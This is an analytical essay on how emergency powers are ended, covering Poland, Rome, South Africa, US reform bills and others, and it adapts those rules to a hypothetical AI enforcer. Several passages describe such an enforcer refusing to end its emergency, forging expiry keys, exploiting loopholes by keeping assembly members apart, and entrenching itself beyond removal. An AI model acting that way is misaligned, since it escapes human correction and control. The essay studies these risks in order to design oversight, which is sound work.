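An AI enforcer might never choose to end its own emergency, so the people who wrote its mandate would need a rule that ended the emergency even if the enforcer disagreed. States have tried or considered five such rules: a fixed time limit, larger majorities for later renewals, approval by a separate body, review by judges, and lifting the powers in stages.

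### Sunset clauses with a hard maximum

Unlike a sunset clause, which allows renewal, a hard maximum forbids it beyond a certain point. In Poland, the president may declare a state of emergency for up to 90 days and, with the consent of the lower house of parliament, extend it once by up to 60 days, so it must end within 150 days.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman praises the Polish drafters for thinking about how emergencies end, but considers the limit a mistake because it stops the emergency even if the danger is at its height. He calls this gap between law and reality "an invitation to lawlessness".

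In September 2021, Poland's president declared an emergency along the border with Belarus, which was steering migrants across it. He extended the emergency once, and it ended on time after about three months. By then parliament had changed the border law to let the interior minister keep people out of the same area by order, and he did so at once. The government obeyed the time limit but kept the main restriction. Egypt got around its own limit by declaring new emergencies. Governments seem to evade hard limits more often by finding a substitute than by openly breaking them.

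Rome's six-month limit worked better for a long time. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over some three hundred years and writes that none overstayed or used his powers to name a successor. The dictator also depended on the Senate for money, so he could not easily have carried on alone.

A hard limit on an AI enforcer would have to bar both a fresh declaration over the same threat and any transfer of emergency powers into the ordinary mandate. It would also have to be backed by something other than the enforcer's own goals, for example robots and surveillance systems that accept emergency commands only with a digital key that people issue and that expires on a set date. A very capable enforcer might forge the key or build robots that need none. The limit would then hold only if the AI's makers had succeeded in building it to let its emergency powers lapse even when it predicts disaster.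 That standard is demanding, but it is necessary because a limit is useless if it holds only when the enforcer agrees with it.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman's alternative sets no final date. He would let the executive act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting. After that, each renewal would need a larger majority than the last, a rule he calls the "supermajoritarian escalator". The table applies this rule to a legislature of 120 seats, the size of Israel's Knesset, and assumes the percentages refer to all members, including absent ones.

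| Stage | How long it lasts | Votes needed | Members who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | One or two weeks | None | None |
| First approval, by simple majority | Two or three months | 61 | 60 |
| First renewal, 60 per cent | Two months | 72 | 49 |
| Second renewal, 70 per cent | Two months | 84 | 37 |
| Every later renewal, 80 per cent | Two months each | 96 | 25 |

A governing coalition with 68 seats could approve the emergency by itself. It would need four opposition votes for the first renewal, 16 for the second and 28 of the opposition's 52 for the third. From about the seventh month, the emergency could continue only if most opposition members also thought it necessary.

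Ackerman expects this to change how presidents and legislators behave from the start. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers cautiously. Legislators who care about civil liberties can support the emergency after an attack, when opposing it would be hopeless, and vote against it a few months later without looking weak.

The required majority also falls in steps after an emergency ends. If an emergency lapses when renewal requires 80 per cent, a new declaration needs 80 per cent too, falling to 70 per cent after two months and then to 60 and 50. This would have blocked the Egyptian method of waiting a day or two after an emergency lapsed and declaring a new one, if the government had not controlled nearly all the votes.

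South Africa's constitution is the only one Ackerman found that requires a larger majority to keep extending an emergency. A simple majority of Parliament can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and extend it once, for up to three months. Every later extension needs 60 per cent. Ackerman thought this too low because the governing African National Congress then held 266 of 400 seats, or 66.5 per cent. The rule has apparently never been seriously tested. When COVID-19 arrived, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead, and a minister extended it month by month for two years.

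Even an 80 per cent threshold for renewal would not restrain a dominant party. El Salvador's legislature has renewed its emergency with 57 of 60 votes, or 95 per cent. It also matters whether the threshold applies to all members or only to votes cast. The Knesset's 29 to 7 vote for renewal in December 2024 would have just met an 80 per cent threshold based on votes cast, although fewer than a quarter of all members voted in favour.

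An AI enforcer would need an assembly that it did not choose, and it would probably supply most of the evidence that members saw. Ackerman saw a similar problem with governments. One that needs opposition votes can no longer rely on party loyalty to survive a scandal, so the escalator gives it a stronger reason to hide its mistakes. He would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all documents and report before every vote. The majority would choose each chair from three opposition candidates. For an enforcer, these rules on information might matter more than the percentages, because members who know only what it tells them could approve almost anything, even by 96 votes to 24.

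### Approval by a separate body

Most reform proposals in the United States would let Congress, rather than the president, decide whether an emergency continues. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, a declaration would end after 30 days unless both houses approved it, and an approved emergency could last up to a year. Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act* explains that any member could force a vote and that senators could not delay it with a filibuster. A majority in either house could end an emergency by withholding approval, whereas ending one over a president's veto now takes two-thirds of both houses.

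The bill has come close to a full vote several times. An earlier version cleared a Senate committee 12–2 in July 2019, according to POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote on Emergency Powers*, and another cleared a House committee in September 2024. Republican Chip Roy and Democrat Steve Cohen reintroduced it on 20 August 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval* (2026).

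Other plans differ mainly in their deadlines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* (2025), a January 2025 bill, also allows 30 days. A third bill would require congressional approval and end every emergency after five years. It had not moved past committee referral in June 2025, according to Congress Docket's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025). Law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver would allow only 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, as EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports.

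None of these proposals had become law by late 2026. Pending bills lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats won both houses in November, but Diamond thinks Trump would almost certainly veto any bill that reduced his powers. If he did, reformers would need a two-thirds majority in each house to pass a law that let Congress end future emergencies without one.

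Requiring Congress to approve emergencies would constrain a president whose party lacked a majority, but it would do less when the same party controlled both branches. If the rule covered sanctions, Congress would also have some fifty emergencies to approve each year, and members might well pass them in a batch.

The harder problem with an AI enforcer is making it comply after the separate body votes no. A legislature can cut off a president's money, and officials may refuse his orders. The body supervising an enforcer would need control of something the enforcer could not quickly replace, such as its electricity, the factories that make its chips, or the keys to its robots. But a rival could seize the factories or threaten the body's members, and so disarm the enforcer without having to defeat it. The makers would have to accept some of this risk, because without such a control nobody could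 stop the enforcer.

### Court review of whether the need continues

Outside Colombia, judges have rarely been willing to rule on whether an emergency still exists. Ackerman thinks it is a mistake to rely on judges alone to control a panic. He gives them a supporting role, enforcing the voting rules and protecting detainees from mistreatment.

American judges have become quicker to act. Chachko notes in Notice & Comment that an American citizen held at Guantánamo waited three years for the Supreme Court to require even basic procedures. When the government recently sought to deport alleged Venezuelan gang members under a 1798 wartime law, the Court intervened within weeks. A federal judge also blocked Trump's use of the National Guard in Oregon because his reasons were "simply untethered to facts".

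Diamond wants judges to go further when the government appears to be acting in bad faith, by holding evidentiary hearings and examining whether the stated emergency is a pretext. Somin would let them decide whether sanctions really respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat". Under both proposals, judges would review the need for emergency measures as well as their scope. Promises of strict review may not be enough, though. France's highest administrative court had promised the strictest level of scrutiny, but Johnson reports that judges applied a lower one to nearly half of the measures.

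A court supervising an AI enforcer should put the burden of proof on the enforcer at each renewal, so that missing evidence counts against extending the emergency. Inspectors could check the enforcer's claims about large projects, but they would struggle to check a claim that a new method could produce a rival on a few ordinary computers. The judges would probably need AI systems to follow the enforcer's reasoning, and a system good enough to audit the enforcer might itself be a potential rival.

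This problem may be avoidable, because checking a result is often easier than finding it. The enforcer could demonstrate the new method on a small scale in a sealed laboratory while weaker AI tools and human experts watched. But some dangers would be too great to demonstrate safely, and for those the court would have to choose between trusting the enforcer and letting the power lapse.

### Lifting the powers in stages

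The last method is to withdraw one power at a time and observe the effects. This tests whether the emergency is still needed, with less risk than ending everything at once.

England left its COVID-19 lockdown this way in 2021. In February the government published a plan with four steps, at least five weeks apart, and set conditions for each, including the effect of vaccines and the pressure on hospitals. When a more infectious variant spread, ministers postponed the last step from 21 June to 19 July, then lifted most of the remaining legal limits. The method suited an epidemic because officials could count infections every day, expect a mistake to show up within weeks, and bring back restrictions if necessary.

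Rare attacks are much harder to learn from. France had given up its emergency search power shortly before the Nice attack, but searches would probably not have stopped the attacker because the intelligence services had not known of him. The attack showed that France was still in danger, which nobody doubted, but it provided very little evidence about whether France needed that power.

A quiet period is more informative after some powers have been lifted than while all remain in force. In the earlier example, a surviving threat would produce a successful attack about once in ten years under full powers. If withdrawing one power raised this to once in five years, five quiet years would lower the estimated chance that the threat survives from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent, compared with 37 per cent under full powers.

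Lifting emergency powers in stages to test whether each is still needed assumes that the threat does not respond to the test. A rival AI that knew the schedule could stay hidden until the enforcer had given up its last power, so a quiet period would prove little. The enforcer would also need to order the steps by how easily it could reverse them. It could first give up searches made without a specific reason, because it could resume them the next day. It should give up control over large stocks of chips last, because a rival trained before it regained control could spread too many copies of itself to be recalled. Staged lifting could safely remove many of the powers that harm people most, but it could not safely show that the last one was unnecessary.

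### Whether any legal limit binds in a crisis

Posner and Vermeule doubt that legal rules of this kind restrain governments much. They argue that legislatures and courts act too slowly and know too little to control the executive in a crisis, so they give it broad powers and approve what it has already done. They think public opinion and the wish to win the next election restrain presidents more than statutes do.

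Recent American experience supports them in part. According to *Civil Society Groups to House*, a statement from the advocacy group Demand Progress, both houses of Congress adopted a resolution directing the president to withdraw from the war with Iran, but the Pentagon kept fighting. This is a weak test because the resolution was concurrent and so probably has no legal force after *Chadha*.

A better test came in Washington, D.C. In August 2025 Trump took control of the city's police under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. Elizabeth Goitein writes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that he threatened to declare a national emergency to keep control, although none of the 137 powers that such a declaration unlocks covers the city's police. Congress did not extend the deadline, and his control ended in September. A short, clear limit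 therefore held despite his threat, though he kept National Guard troops in the city under other authority.

If Posner and Vermeule are right, an AI enforcer would be harder to restrain than a president. They are fairly relaxed about weak legal limits because they trust politics to keep presidents in check. An enforcer that faced no election and needed no popular support would escape the political limits as well. Its makers would have to rely on its design and on whatever physical controls people kept.

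### When one failure is final

A state can usually survive ending an emergency too early. If an attack follows, people die, but parliament can restore the powers within days, as France did after Nice. An AI enforcer might not be able to recover from the same mistake. If a rival escaped during a lapse and defeated it, nobody would be left to declare a new emergency. On this argument, a hard time limit on the enforcer's powers is reckless, because it sets the date on which protection ends before anyone can know what will be happening then.

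Ackerman's own reasoning gives the argument some support. He designed the escalator for occasional terrorist attacks, which a state can expect to outlast, and he concedes that a free hand for the executive "may well be a plausible response when confronting an existential threat". His scheme also lets 25 members out of 120 end the emergency. That gives a small group a great deal of power when everyone's survival may depend on the result, and a rival would need to bribe or frighten only those 25.

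Keeping the emergency in force can also be an irreversible mistake, if a faulty enforcer uses it to make itself impossible to remove. Suppose the chance of this is 0.1 per cent a year, which grows to nearly 10 per cent over a century. Suppose also that giving up the powers would raise the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point a year while the threat lasted. Letting them lapse by mistake for 30 days would then add about 0.08 percentage points, roughly the same risk as ten more months of emergency rule.

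The figures are invented, and they favour the reply by spreading the danger of a lapse evenly over the year, whereas a rival that knew the date could prepare and strike in that month. But they show that the danger depends heavily on how long the lapse lasts. A mistaken lapse is much less dangerous if an assembly can quickly reverse it and ordinary inspections continue in the meantime.

The objection therefore succeeds against a Polish-style maximum, which would forbid the enforcer to act even if everyone could see a rival being built. It is much weaker against a rule under which the powers lapse unless a large enough majority renews them. Such a rule still carries some risk of disaster, but so does letting the enforcer decide, and the risk of letting it decide grows with every year that nobody can remove the enforcer.

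### A worked clause

The following clause combines the rules. It assumes that member states elect an assembly of 120 people and that the enforcer has no part in choosing, paying or removing them.

1. **Term.** The enforcer may use a published list of exceptional powers for 14 days if it has evidence that an identifiable group is building a rival. The mere possibility of a rival is not enough. Each approval by the assembly lasts 60 days.
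2. **Renewing body.** Only the assembly can continue the emergency. It meets on fixed dates, whether or not the enforcer calls it, and votes at least ten days before each 60-day term ends. If a renewal fails, there is time for a second vote before the powers lapse.
3. **Majority.** The first approval needs 61 votes, the next 72, the next 84 and every later one 96, counting absent members as votes against. The emergency would thus need 96 votes to continue past its 194th day. After a lapse, a new emergency over the same project starts at the level that failed and drops one step every 60 days. Evidence of a different project, which the inspectors must confirm, starts again at 61.
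4. **Evidence.** Three weeks before each renewal vote, the enforcer gives all its evidence to a panel of inspectors, most of them chosen by members who opposed the last renewal. For the first approval it does so within three days of using the powers. The panel checks what it can with its own measurements and reports to the whole assembly. It may withhold from the public only details that would help someone build a rival. The enforcer also publishes the name of everyone it detains, with the reason, within a month. Ackerman found a similar duty in Ethiopia's constitution, where it falls to an independent board.
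5. **If no vote is held.** The powers end with the term. The keys to the emergency systems expire, the enforcer releases anyone it holds without charge, and only its ordinary inspections continue. If an attack prevents the assembly from meeting, the current term runs for one extra period of 30 days and no longer. A version of the American bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act*, is more generous, because its 30 days start only when Congress is able to convene. An enforcer could exploit that wording by keeping the members apart.
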